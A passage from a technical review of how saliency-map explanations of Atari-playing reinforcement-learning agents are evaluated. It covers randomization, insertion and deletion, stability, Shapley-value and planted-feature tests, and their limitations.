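This changed the rankings considerably, though no method was best on every task. Guided Backpropagation, which had ranked below plain gradients and SmoothGrad in the original test, now ranked above both. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, as they should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below them.

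Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves from 0 to 1, based on how steady their results were under minor disturbances and how strongly they changed under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of task and methods, the efficient test scored highest in nine, the smooth test in seven and the original in none. Many of the gaps between tests were smaller than the spread between runs, and no score was above 0.74.

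The efficient test also has a limitation, because a histogram doesn't record where each score is on the map. The table shows invented maps, each made of four equal regions. Each map's scores are sorted into four equal bins between its lowest and highest score.

| Map | Ball | Paddle | Brick | Score display | Rank correlation with trained map | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
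| Random network A | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Random network B | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A passes easily even though its regions are still in the same order. B's four scores have only changed places, so it fails even though the map now highlights the paddle instead of the ball. Black areas are also a problem because, if 80% of the pixels score zero under any weights, they stay in one bin and the map's complexity can't rise much.

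The smooth test has a different problem with agents. It averages maps over noisy copies of each screen, but random noise makes the outputs of these DQNs erratic, so the averaged maps might describe a malfunctioning network. The test is also slow for perturbation methods. At three seconds per map, mapping 50 noisy copies of a screen for the trained network and for each of five randomized ones would take 15 minutes, or more than ten days for 1,000 screens. The efficient test would take under two hours for the same 1,000 screens.

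### What the Atari studies checked

The two Atari studies led by Huber tested some of these criticisms. The 2022 benchmark accounted for signs, and its conflicting results for LIME are direct evidence that the choice of measure can determine whether a method passes the test on an agent. The 2021 study of LRP on Pac-Man noted that blank areas affect SSIM, but neither study scored the nonblank pixels separately, so the size of that effect in tests on agents is unknown.

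Both studies randomized only from the output layer back and used only ordinary games, so they can't show how much similarity the trained lower layers preserve, or whether a task with an irrelevant second object would change any verdict. They also came before the two revised tests. The easiest next step would be to rescore the saved maps without their blank pixels, since this needs no new runs of the network. Noise Sensitivity's result would be the most likely to change.

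## Do the maps stay the same from run to run?

Whether the maps stay the same depends on what changes between runs. Researchers can rerun the explainer on the same screen and agent, alter the screen slightly, or retrain the agent from a new random seed (the number that sets its starting weights and random choices). They use "stability" to mean consistency in any of these cases. If the map changes when only the explainer is rerun, the change is error, because the network and screen are the same. If the screen or agent changes, a faithful map may have to change too.

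### Rerunning the explainer

Occlusion Sensitivity, Noise Sensitivity and SARFA replace pixels at fixed positions with black, grey or a blur, so a rerun gives the same map. Filling with random noise instead would make the maps vary. RISE uses random masks, and LIME uses random combinations of superpixels, so their maps differ each time. Fixing the seed makes these maps repeat exactly, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it.

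A RISE score is an average over N independent masks, so its standard error is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of one mask's contribution. Going from 1,000 masks to 3,000 cuts the error by about 42%, and halving it takes four times as many masks. Huber and colleagues used 1,000 masks per map, although their best-scoring RISE setting used 3,000. That setting also had a finer grid, a different p and a softmax, so lower sampling error may not be the only reason it scored better.

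In the ball-and-paddle case with p = ½, the expected RISE scores are 3.5 for the ball and 2.75 for a patch of background. With 1,000 masks, the gap of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.13, so the ball almost always ranks above the patch. Two background patches have the same expected score, but their estimated scores typically differ by about 0.14, so their order varies randomly from run to run.

Now suppose the agent is in a better position, and the Q-values are 50 and 53 instead of 2 and 5. The expected gap is still 0.75, but its standard error rises to 2.3, and the ball ranks below the background patch in more than a third of runs. This happens because RISE divides by pN, the expected number of masks that leave a pixel visible, instead of the actual number. A pixel that happens to be visible in 520 masks instead of 500 scores 4% too high, which is about 2 points when the outputs are near 50.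 Dividing by the actual count would reduce the standard error of the gap to about 0.06, whatever the level of the Q-values.

This calculation ignores the half-covered pixels in real RISE masks, and a masked screen may have a much lower Q-value than the real one. But the problem could well affect the 2022 benchmark, because its RISE maps used raw Q-values, and these reached about 50 in some Pac-Man states.

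LIME doesn't have this problem, because the constant term in its linear model absorbs the general level of the Q-value. With an ordinary least-squares fit and enough samples, its random error comes only from what the linear model can't fit, so if every superpixel added its own fixed amount to the Q-value, every rerun would give the same weights. In the ball-and-paddle case, the linear model is off by 0.75 on every screen, and with 1,000 samples each weight of 1.5 has a standard error of about 0.05.

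### How large is the variation in practice?

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much an Atari agent's saliency maps vary from run to run. The standard deviations in the 2022 benchmark are across states, so they don't show how much two maps of the same state would differ. Measurements on other networks disagree widely.

*Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) measured how consistent RISE maps of photographs were between runs. The consistency score was 0.957 with 100 masks, 0.996 with 1,000 and 0.999 with 4,000. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar check on Aurora, a weather-forecasting network. The average correlation between maps from independent sets of masks was only about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. This check is preliminary and covers nine variants of the paper's test cases.

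Both sets of results fit the square-root rule. If the variance of the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the correlation between two runs should be

r = 1 / (1 + k/N)

where k is the number of masks at which the noise is as large as the real variation in the map. A k of about 500 fits both weather figures. If Sakowicz's score behaves like a correlation, a k of about 4.5 fits all three of the photograph figures. The weather network therefore needs about a hundred times as many masks for the same consistency, so neither result tells us whether 1,000 masks are enough for a DQN.

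Grid size also affects how stable the maps are. Sakowicz observed that maps from grids with fewer than about six cells a side settle quickly, while those from grids with more than twelve stay noisy unless RISE uses over 10,000 masks. The benchmark's 8×8 grid lies between these sizes. One of the best settings in its search had a 24×24 grid and only 2,500 masks, which by this rule should give quite noisy maps.

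*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* gives the most pessimistic result. It compared three RISE maps of each photograph, each made with a different set of 32,768 masks, and counted the maps as converged if no two were further apart than a set distance. Of 1,000 photographs, 389 met this standard. But the researchers chose the cut-off from the peak of a histogram of distances and checked it by eye, so the other 611 didn't necessarily have visibly different maps. An absolute distance also shrinks when the whole map gets fainter, even if its pattern is no more consistent.

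Running the test on an Atari agent would be easy. At the benchmark's speed of 1.54 seconds per map, making two RISE maps for each of 1,000 states would take less than an hour.

### Slightly changing the screen

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews several definitions of stability under small input changes. One requires similar inputs to have similar explanations, and another requires minimal change in the explanation when unimportant features vary slightly. The second is closer to what we want for an agent, but it is hard to apply because we would use the map to identify the unimportant features in the first place.

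The two scores that researchers have used on Atari agents follow the first definition. Zuo and colleagues report the Local Lipschitz Estimate (LLE), which looks for the largest change in the map relative to the change in the screen:

LLE(s) = max ‖m(s) − m(s′)‖ / ‖s − s′‖, over all s′ within a distance ε of s

Here m(s) is the map of screen s, and lower is better. They also report sparseness, the Gini index of the absolute scores, which is 0% for a uniform map and close to 100% when a few pixels have nearly all the saliency. The table gives both measures for the PPO agents, in percent.

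| | Enduro LLE | Enduro sparseness | Seaquest LLE | Seaquest sparseness | Ms. Pac-Man LLE | Ms. Pac-Man sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 47.9 | **90.2** | 17.3 | **97.7** | 9.1 | **96.6** |
| RISE | **0.01** | 0.5 | **0.02** | 1.4 | **0.01** | 0.59 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.25 | 82.9 | 0.12 | 75.1 | 0.17 | 57.4 |
| SARFA | 0.26 | 77.0 | 0.13 | 75.2 | 0.13 | 66.5 |
| Explainer | 0.22 | 81.2 | 0.9 | 97.5 | 0.22 | 81.2 |
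| VisionMask | 0.5 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 97.6 | 0.2 | 89.5 |

RISE has the best LLE in all six environments in the study, including the three not shown, but its maps are nearly uniform, with sparseness between 0.5% and 2%. If the scores within a map roughly follow a bell curve, the 0.59% sparseness in Ms. Pac-Man means that they typically vary by only about 1% of their average. A completely uniform map would explain nothing, yet its LLE would be zero, the best possible value.

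Zuo and colleagues attribute RISE's result to the neighbouring screens, which they made with the same kind of perturbation RISE uses. That may contribute, but the flatness of RISE's maps probably matters more, since nearly flat maps differ little from one another. LLE also depends on a map's scale, so halving every score halves the LLE without changing the order of the pixels. Rescaling every map to the same mean and spread before computing LLE would show whether RISE's faint pattern is stable too.

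LIME has the worst LLE in all six environments. Its superpixels are a likely cause, because a slight change to the screen can move their borders, which changes the score of every pixel between the old and new borders. Sampling may also contribute. If LIME or RISE draws new samples for each neighbouring screen, its maps differ even when the screens are nearly identical, and LLE magnifies that difference by dividing it by a tiny ‖s − s′‖. Evaluators should reuse the same random draws for both screens to keep rerun error out of the score.

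Zuo and colleagues conclude that VisionMask has the best balance between stability and sparseness. When they compare versions of VisionMask, they measure this balance by dividing sparseness by LLE. By that ratio, Explainer comes first in Enduro, Noise Sensitivity in Seaquest and SARFA in Ms. Pac-Man, so VisionMask doesn't lead in any of the three Atari games. The ratio is a crude way to combine the two measures, but the claim of best balance needs some other justification.

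### Relative changes

Relative Input Stability (RIS) replaces absolute changes with percentage changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed a family of relative measures and found several popular explanation methods unstable. In the version used by Xiong and colleagues, e(x) is the explanation of input x, and the score is

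RIS = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min ), over nearby inputs x′

The divisions inside the norms are pixel by pixel, and ε_min is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Lower values are again better.

| | Breakout RIS | Pong RIS |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | **0.109** | 0.758 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.375 | **0.044** |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.649 | 3.570 |
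| SARFA | 0.653 | 2.291 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.659 | 5.490 |

Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP are the most stable methods in both games. GradientSHAP is the least stable in both, although it also uses gradients. It is the only one of the five methods that samples randomly, so rerun error may be inflating its score. The benchmark didn't run RISE or LIME on images.

Multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change its RIS, which solves the problem of scale, but RISE's high floor still affects the result. If a pixel's score goes from 1 to 2, it has changed by 100%, but if the whole map is 99 points higher, the same pixel goes from 100 to 101 and has changed by 1%. The percentage change is also undefined for black pixels, which have a value of zero, and for pixels with a saliency of zero. The constant ε_min doesn't prevent either division by zero, so the result depends on how the software handles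 them.

Both scores can penalize a correct map. Suppose the ball in Breakout moves by two pixels. Few pixels change, but the best action may change, and the bright spot in a map that highlights the ball has to move too. A map that always highlights the same bricks would get a perfect score. Relative Output Stability, one of the alternatives in Agarwal and colleagues' family, helps with this by dividing by the change in the network's outputs instead of its inputs, so a large change in the map counts for less if the Q-values also changed a lot.

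### Retraining the agent

Training the same algorithm on the same game with a new seed produces a different network. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary, notes that researchers often train several agents for this reason, and that choosing which seeds to report can bias the results.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues offer the best evidence on how maps differ between seeds in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with DQN, QR-DQN (a version that predicts a distribution of future rewards), PPO and A2C (an actor-critic method) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. They used ten seeds for each algorithm and game, for a total of 160 agents with nearly the same network architecture. They computed maps with LRP on 50 fixed screens per game, then added up the saliency on each object, such as the ball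 or the bricks. Because the screens stayed the same throughout training, any change in an object's share of the saliency had to come from changes in the weights.

In Breakout, saliency for all four algorithms moved away from the bricks and the score display and towards the ball and paddle early in training, before the agents' scores had clearly improved. Later, the bricks' share of saliency rose to about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN but stayed at about 20% for PPO and A2C.

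To compare this divergence with the variation between seeds, the researchers measured the distance between the object shares of every pair of agents and ranked all the distances. The statistic they used, ANOSIM, is

R = (r_between − r_within) / (n(n − 1)/4)

where r_between is the average rank for pairs trained with different algorithms, r_within is the average rank for pairs trained with the same one, and n is the number of agents. R is 1 if every pair from different algorithms is further apart than every pair from the same algorithm, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference. With 40 agents per game, R was 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man.

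Seeds therefore matter much less than the choice of algorithm. But R uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between seeds. The study shows that variation only as shaded bands of one standard deviation on its graphs. Totals per object are also much coarser than maps, since two agents could both have 60% of their saliency on the bricks and still highlight different bricks.

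With five seeds per algorithm, the differences between algorithms also appeared when the maps were made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of Noise Sensitivity. The exact shares varied, and for PPO and A2C, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight than the other methods did. In a custom version of Pong, all three methods put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, which is not counted in the object shares.

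This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three replications measured changes in the last hidden layer instead of the network's outputs. These measurements leave out the output weights, so they can show which objects affect the network's internal features but not how the agent uses those features to choose an action.

### When two seeds should have different maps

The study's behavioural test gives better evidence that the maps reflect real differences between agents. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks in Breakout, the DQN and QR-DQN agents, the only ones whose maps highlighted the bricks, lost nearly all their reward at some points in training. The PPO and A2C agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

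The researchers also traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, a store of past play that DQN and QR-DQN reuse during training. With larger buffers, the bricks' share in DQN agents rose from about 25% to about 60%, and the agents became more sensitive to recolouring. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

Seeds can produce real differences in the same way, since they change what an agent experiences and which features it learns first. Two agents could act identically in play and still have different faithful maps. In a version of Breakout where every brick is worth one point, the score display would always equal the number of missing bricks. One agent could estimate its future reward from the display and another from the wall, and their Q-values would match on every screen that occurs in play. Blacking out the display would affect only the first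 agent, so a faithful map would highlight the display for the first agent and the bricks for the second.

When maps differ between two agents trained with different seeds, the evaluator should first rerun the explainer several times on each agent. If the maps of one agent differ from each other as much as they differ from the other agent's maps, sampling error can explain the difference. If they don't, the evaluator should alter the object on which the maps disagree and see whether the two agents respond differently, as in the recoloured-brick test of DQN and PPO.

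## Does passing these tests show that a map is faithful to the policy?

Passing these tests does not show that a map is faithful, because a map can pass them and still be useless or wrong as an account of what the agent relies on in play. A method's failure is more informative than a pass, though it still needs interpreting. Most of the tests also measure the network's output on one screen at a time, whereas a policy is a rule for acting on every screen.

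### Maps that pass and explain nothing

Suppose a program computes a random seed from a network's weights and uses it to fill the map with random scores. Changing any weight changes the seed, so randomizing the output layer gives an unrelated map, with a rank correlation of about 0.01 with the original. The map is also the same on every rerun and for every screen, so it gets a perfect stability score, as a blank map does. It contains no information about the ball, the paddle or anything else on the screen.

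This map would score no better than the random baseline on an insertion curve, so running several tests is better than running one. But a map can also be chosen for its insertion score. Suppose a game's background isn't black, the test uses a black fill, and restoring the ball raises the Q-value by 1. Restoring any one of 7,000 background pixels changes the Q-value by only 0.001, with an increase for half of them and a decrease for the other half. These effects add up, so restoring the whole background has no net effect.

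| Order of restoration | Average rise in Q-value along the curve |
|---|---|
| Ball, then background in random order | 1.00 |
| Background pixels that raise the Q-value, then those that lower it, then ball | 1.75 |

The map that ranks the ball last wins easily, and it wins on deletion by the same margin because the effects are additive. It passes the randomization test because new weights change which background pixels help. It is also stable because those pixels are the same on every screen.

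This map correctly shows what covering each pixel does to the Q-value. But the background never changes during play, so it can't be the reason the agent goes left in one state and right in another. Limiting the highlighted area helps avoid maps like this. If a map may highlight only 1% of the screen, the best 70 background pixels raise the Q-value by 0.07, which is less than the ball does. VisionMask's area term may protect it somewhat in the same way, but a real network could respond strongly to a much smaller set of odd pixels.

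### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose an agent moves right if it sees cue A or cue B. The Q-value of moving right is 5 if at least one cue is visible and 2 otherwise, and the Q-value of moving left is always 3. The screen also has a score display that affects nothing. The table gives each region's saliency score when RISE and LIME hide each region half the time.

| Region | Occlusion Sensitivity | RISE | LIME |
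|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Cue B | 0 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Score display | 0 | 4.25 | 0 |

Occlusion Sensitivity gives each cue a score of zero because removing either one alone changes nothing. Noise Sensitivity and SARFA also give both cues zero. Yet removing both lowers the Q-value of moving right to 2, and the agent moves left. Each zero correctly describes the effect of removing one region, but a reader of the map would conclude that the agent ignores both cues.

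RISE and LIME find the cues because they hide several regions at once. The insertion curve has its own blind spot, however:

| Order of regions | Insertion | Area | Deletion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, display | 2, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 3.5 |
| A, display, B | 2, 5, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.5 |
| Display, A, B | 2, 2, 5, 5 | 3.5 | 5, 5, 5, 2 | 4.5 |

A map that ranks cue B below the useless display still gets the best possible insertion score. The mistake shows up only in the deletion curve, which the 2022 benchmark left out.

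Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give a similar example. A self-driving car reaches a junction with a sign showing a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles. Seeing either is enough to make it turn right with probability 1, and with neither it turns at random. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become visible, so each cue gets

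φ = ½ · [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The two values add up to 0.5, the full effect of the sign. This is a sensible way to share credit, but it doesn't show what the car reads. On its route, the right arrow always appears with 10 miles, and the left arrow at the next junction always appears with 2. A car that reads only the arrow would drive exactly like one that can use either cue.

Beechey and colleagues mainly fill in a hidden feature by averaging over states the agent visits that match the visible features. Both cars then get 0.25 for each cue, so the scores don't show that only one of them uses the distance. Combining features from different states instead correctly gives the arrow-only car 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance. But this requires testing a car on a right arrow with 2 miles, a sign that never appears, which brings back the problem of screens that never occur in play.

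*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Ranking a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scoring features one by one fails even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead. An evaluator of an Atari agent could do this by hiding pairs of objects as well as single ones, which for ten objects means only 45 pairs.

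Redundant cues also cause trouble for *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an ambitious attempt to define the correct map. It starts from a map whose scores, added up over any set of removed parts, match the effect of removing that set as closely as possible. The paper proves that such a map, if it exists, is optimal on ten faithfulness measures, including insertion and deletion, and uses it in place of the missing ground truth.

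There isn't always a saliency map whose scores, when summed, correctly rank sets of input features by how much removing them lowers the Q-value. Suppose the Q-value is 5 if at least one of A and B and at least one of C and D are visible, and 2 otherwise. Removing A and B lowers it by 3, as does removing C and D, but removing A and C, or B and D, has no effect. The scores of A and B must therefore add up to more than those of A and C, and those of C and D to more than those of B and D. Adding the two inequalities gives A + B + C + D > A + B + C + D, which is impossible.

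Guo and colleagues trained a network to approximate the ideal map, and it had the best overall scores on the ten measures across 12 tasks. But they had used the same measures to select its training examples, so the result mostly shows that a network can learn to score well on them.

### What a failure rules out

The best argument for these tests is that they can rule out methods. The randomization test, for example, showed that Noise Sensitivity cannot distinguish between actions. If a map implies that blacking out one region will lower the Q-value more than blacking out another, a deletion curve can check that directly, at least for black patches.

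*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, calls randomization checks "necessary" but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. The random-seed map supports the claim that they are not sufficient. Calling them necessary is too strong, because the paper requires the map to change substantially, and a faithful map can stay similar if the trained and randomized networks both respond mainly to the same object. This is one of the main criticisms of the test.

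A weaker condition does survive those criticisms. If two networks use different parts of a screen, a faithful method must give them different maps. To apply it, though, an evaluator needs separate evidence that the networks differ in this way, and randomizing the weights doesn't provide it. High similarity after randomization is therefore a reason to investigate a method. It is decisive only when something else explains it, as Noise Sensitivity's formula does. (The taxonomy's table of published randomization results is blank for LIME and RISE, although the 2022 Atari benchmark had tested both.)

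A faithful map can also get a poor insertion score, as the ball-and-paddle case showed. But a method is much harder to defend if its maps score worse than random maps on both curves and under every plausible fill.

Using several fills also helps narrow down why a region is bright on the map. If it is bright only when the patch is black, the network may be reacting to the blackness. If it is also bright with grey, a blur and the game's own background, the network is probably responding to what the patch covered rather than to the patch's colour. However, the fills can also agree because they share a flaw. In the two-cue case, every fill that hides one cue at a time gives both cues a score of zero.

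### An impossibility theorem and its scope

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing when people use the scores to infer how a model behaves. The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and on a baseline. A linear method's scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. The models must also come from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

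Suppose a network's only input feature is the ball's horizontal position, and the Q-value is 2 at the baseline position and 5 at the current one. Every complete method then gives the ball a score of 3. Moving the ball one pixel to the right might raise the Q-value to 6 in one such network and lower it to 4 in another. The score is 3 in both, so it can't be used to predict whether the move will raise or lower the Q-value.

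Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the standard software for computing Shapley values, meet both conditions. Most of the perturbation methods tested on Atari don't. Sarpong and Commey classify Occlusion Sensitivity and RISE as linear but not complete, and LIME as only partly complete. They don't classify Noise Sensitivity or SARFA, but neither is linear. Doubling every Q-value quadruples every Noise Sensitivity score, and SARFA's scores don't grow in proportion either, because of its softmax.

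The theorem doesn't cover methods that fail to meet its conditions, so a method's falling outside it isn't evidence that the method is good. The theorem also doesn't show that a map is wrong about the quantity it measures. An occlusion score correctly measures the effect of a black patch, but using it to predict the effect of some other change, such as moving the ball, is a mistake. Moving the ball and reading off the new Q-values is a more direct way to learn that effect.

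### From one output to a policy

An insertion curve tracks the network's output for one action on one screen. A policy acts thousands of times in a game, and each action affects which screens come next. Suppose hiding the ball changes the agent's action in only 10 of 1,000 states, but each of those mistakes loses a life. An average over all 1,000 states gives the ten mistakes a weight of 1%, although five are enough to end a game of Breakout. Conversely, hiding the score display could shift every Q-value in every state without ever changing an action.

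Beechey, Smith and Şimşek argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) that explaining an agent's value estimates explains neither its actions nor its performance. In one of their examples, an agent moves on a small grid where going north is always best. The Q-value of north is 8 in both squares of the first row and 9 in both squares of the second. If the agent's position is unknown, the average is 8.5, and learning that it is in the first row lowers this to 8. The row therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent goes north whatever it sees, so hiding the row would change neither its actions nor its reward.

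The 2025 extension separates a feature's influence on the agent's behaviour, on the agent's predictions of future reward, and on the reward the agent actually gets. In the road-sign example, the car loses 1 point per move and gains 10 at its destination. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally short routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The table gives the Shapley value of each cue for the car that can use either one.

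| What the cue influences | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen turn | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Predicted reward | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Actual reward | 0 | 2.5 |

The sign determines the turn at the first junction, but the turn makes no difference to the reward. At the second junction, the car has to guess if the whole sign is hidden, so its expected reward falls from 9 to 4. A map could be faithful to any one of these rows and misleading about the others. Q-value curves correspond roughly to the second row, and advantage curves are closer to the first.

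Explanations of value estimates can also leave out features that are vital to the agent's play. In noughts and crosses, a perfect agent facing a perfect opponent always draws, so its value estimate is zero on every board. No square gets credit for that estimate, even when the agent must block the opponent's line or lose. When Beechey and colleagues explained the agent's performance instead, the opponent's two marks got the most credit.

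The local measure of performance hides a feature only when the agent is in one particular state, and the global measure hides it everywhere. In one grid, the global values were 1.43 for the horizontal position and 0.64 for the vertical position. But in one state the vertical position had a negative local value, because seeing it alone made a wrong move more likely.

Among the Atari tests, Helmboldt's is closest to the global version, because the agent has to keep playing with part of every screen blacked out. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a useful companion test, which removes the features ranked as unimportant and checks whether the agent still plays about as well.

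*BXRL* (2026) explains that these performance values measure only how much a feature's information helps the agent make good decisions. For example, the number of lives left in Breakout strongly affects how many more points the agent can expect, but the lives display gets a value of zero if the best move is the same with one life as with three.

These values are also far harder to compute for Atari. An exact calculation covers every subset of features, and was already near its limit on Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states. An Atari screen has 7,056 pixel positions. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a faster version, but it adds approximation error, according to *BXRL*. Grouping the pixels into ten objects would leave only 1,024 subsets, though the evaluator would still have to decide how the agent acts when an object is hidden.

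People can misread even exact values. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues explained in detail why a taxi's vertical position mattered more than its horizontal one. Two years later, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two positions.

### Planting a feature

Evaluators could avoid some of this uncertainty by building an agent so that they already know part of what drives its actions. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues do this with image classifiers in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024). They retrain a classifier on images containing a small trigger pattern, so that the trigger controls its prediction. They then make a saliency map for an image with the trigger, replace the highlighted pixels with those from a copy without it, and check whether the normal prediction returns.

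Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark to avoid both the unfamiliar images that insertion and deletion tests produce and the altered network that randomization tests use. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for text classifiers that also checks whether the trained model uses the planted shortcut. Without that check, a map could score poorly for correctly not highlighting a shortcut that the model doesn't use.

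For an Atari agent, one could add a marker in the corner of Pong that shows which way to move, and hide the ball in some games so that the agent learns to use the marker. If reversing the marker reverses the agent's moves, a faithful map should highlight the marker when the ball is hidden. Adding two markers, either of which is enough to show the agent which way to move, would test the two-cue problem directly.

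Such an experiment can show whether a method finds that kind of cue in that agent, but not that the method works on ordinary agents, whose cues may be fainter and more mixed together. A map could also highlight the marker and still be wrong about the rest of the screen.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, changed the game itself using Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games that lets experimenters set the position of each object. The game draws every altered screen by its normal rules, which avoids blacked-out areas and patches of noise, though an agent may never reach some of these arrangements in play.

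In one test, Atrey and colleagues examined a well-known claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball through a tunnel in the wall of bricks. Their agent's saliency map was bright around such a tunnel, which seemed to support the claim. They then mirrored the wall, which moved the tunnel to the other side. The bright pattern didn't move with it, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. They concluded that neither the tunnel nor its position relative to the ball and paddle had caused the original pattern.

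This is good evidence against the idea that the agent recognizes tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the map was unfaithful. The agent may have learned about tunnels on only one side, in which case a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. The agent's actions could show whether the map is faithful. If the agent stops aiming at the moved tunnel, the map matches the policy. But if the map doesn't highlight the tunnel and the agent still aims there, the map is missing something that affects the agent's actions.

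Few researchers had made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about game-playing and other reinforcement learning agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Object changes can also work when cues are redundant, since an experimenter can remove A alone, B alone, and then both. Letting the game continue afterwards shows the effect on the final score. But a change can alter more than intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving the ball also changes where the paddle ought to go, so a new action doesn't by itself reveal what the agent was tracking. With a DQN, the experimenter must make the change in all four stacked frames, or the ball will seem to have jumped.
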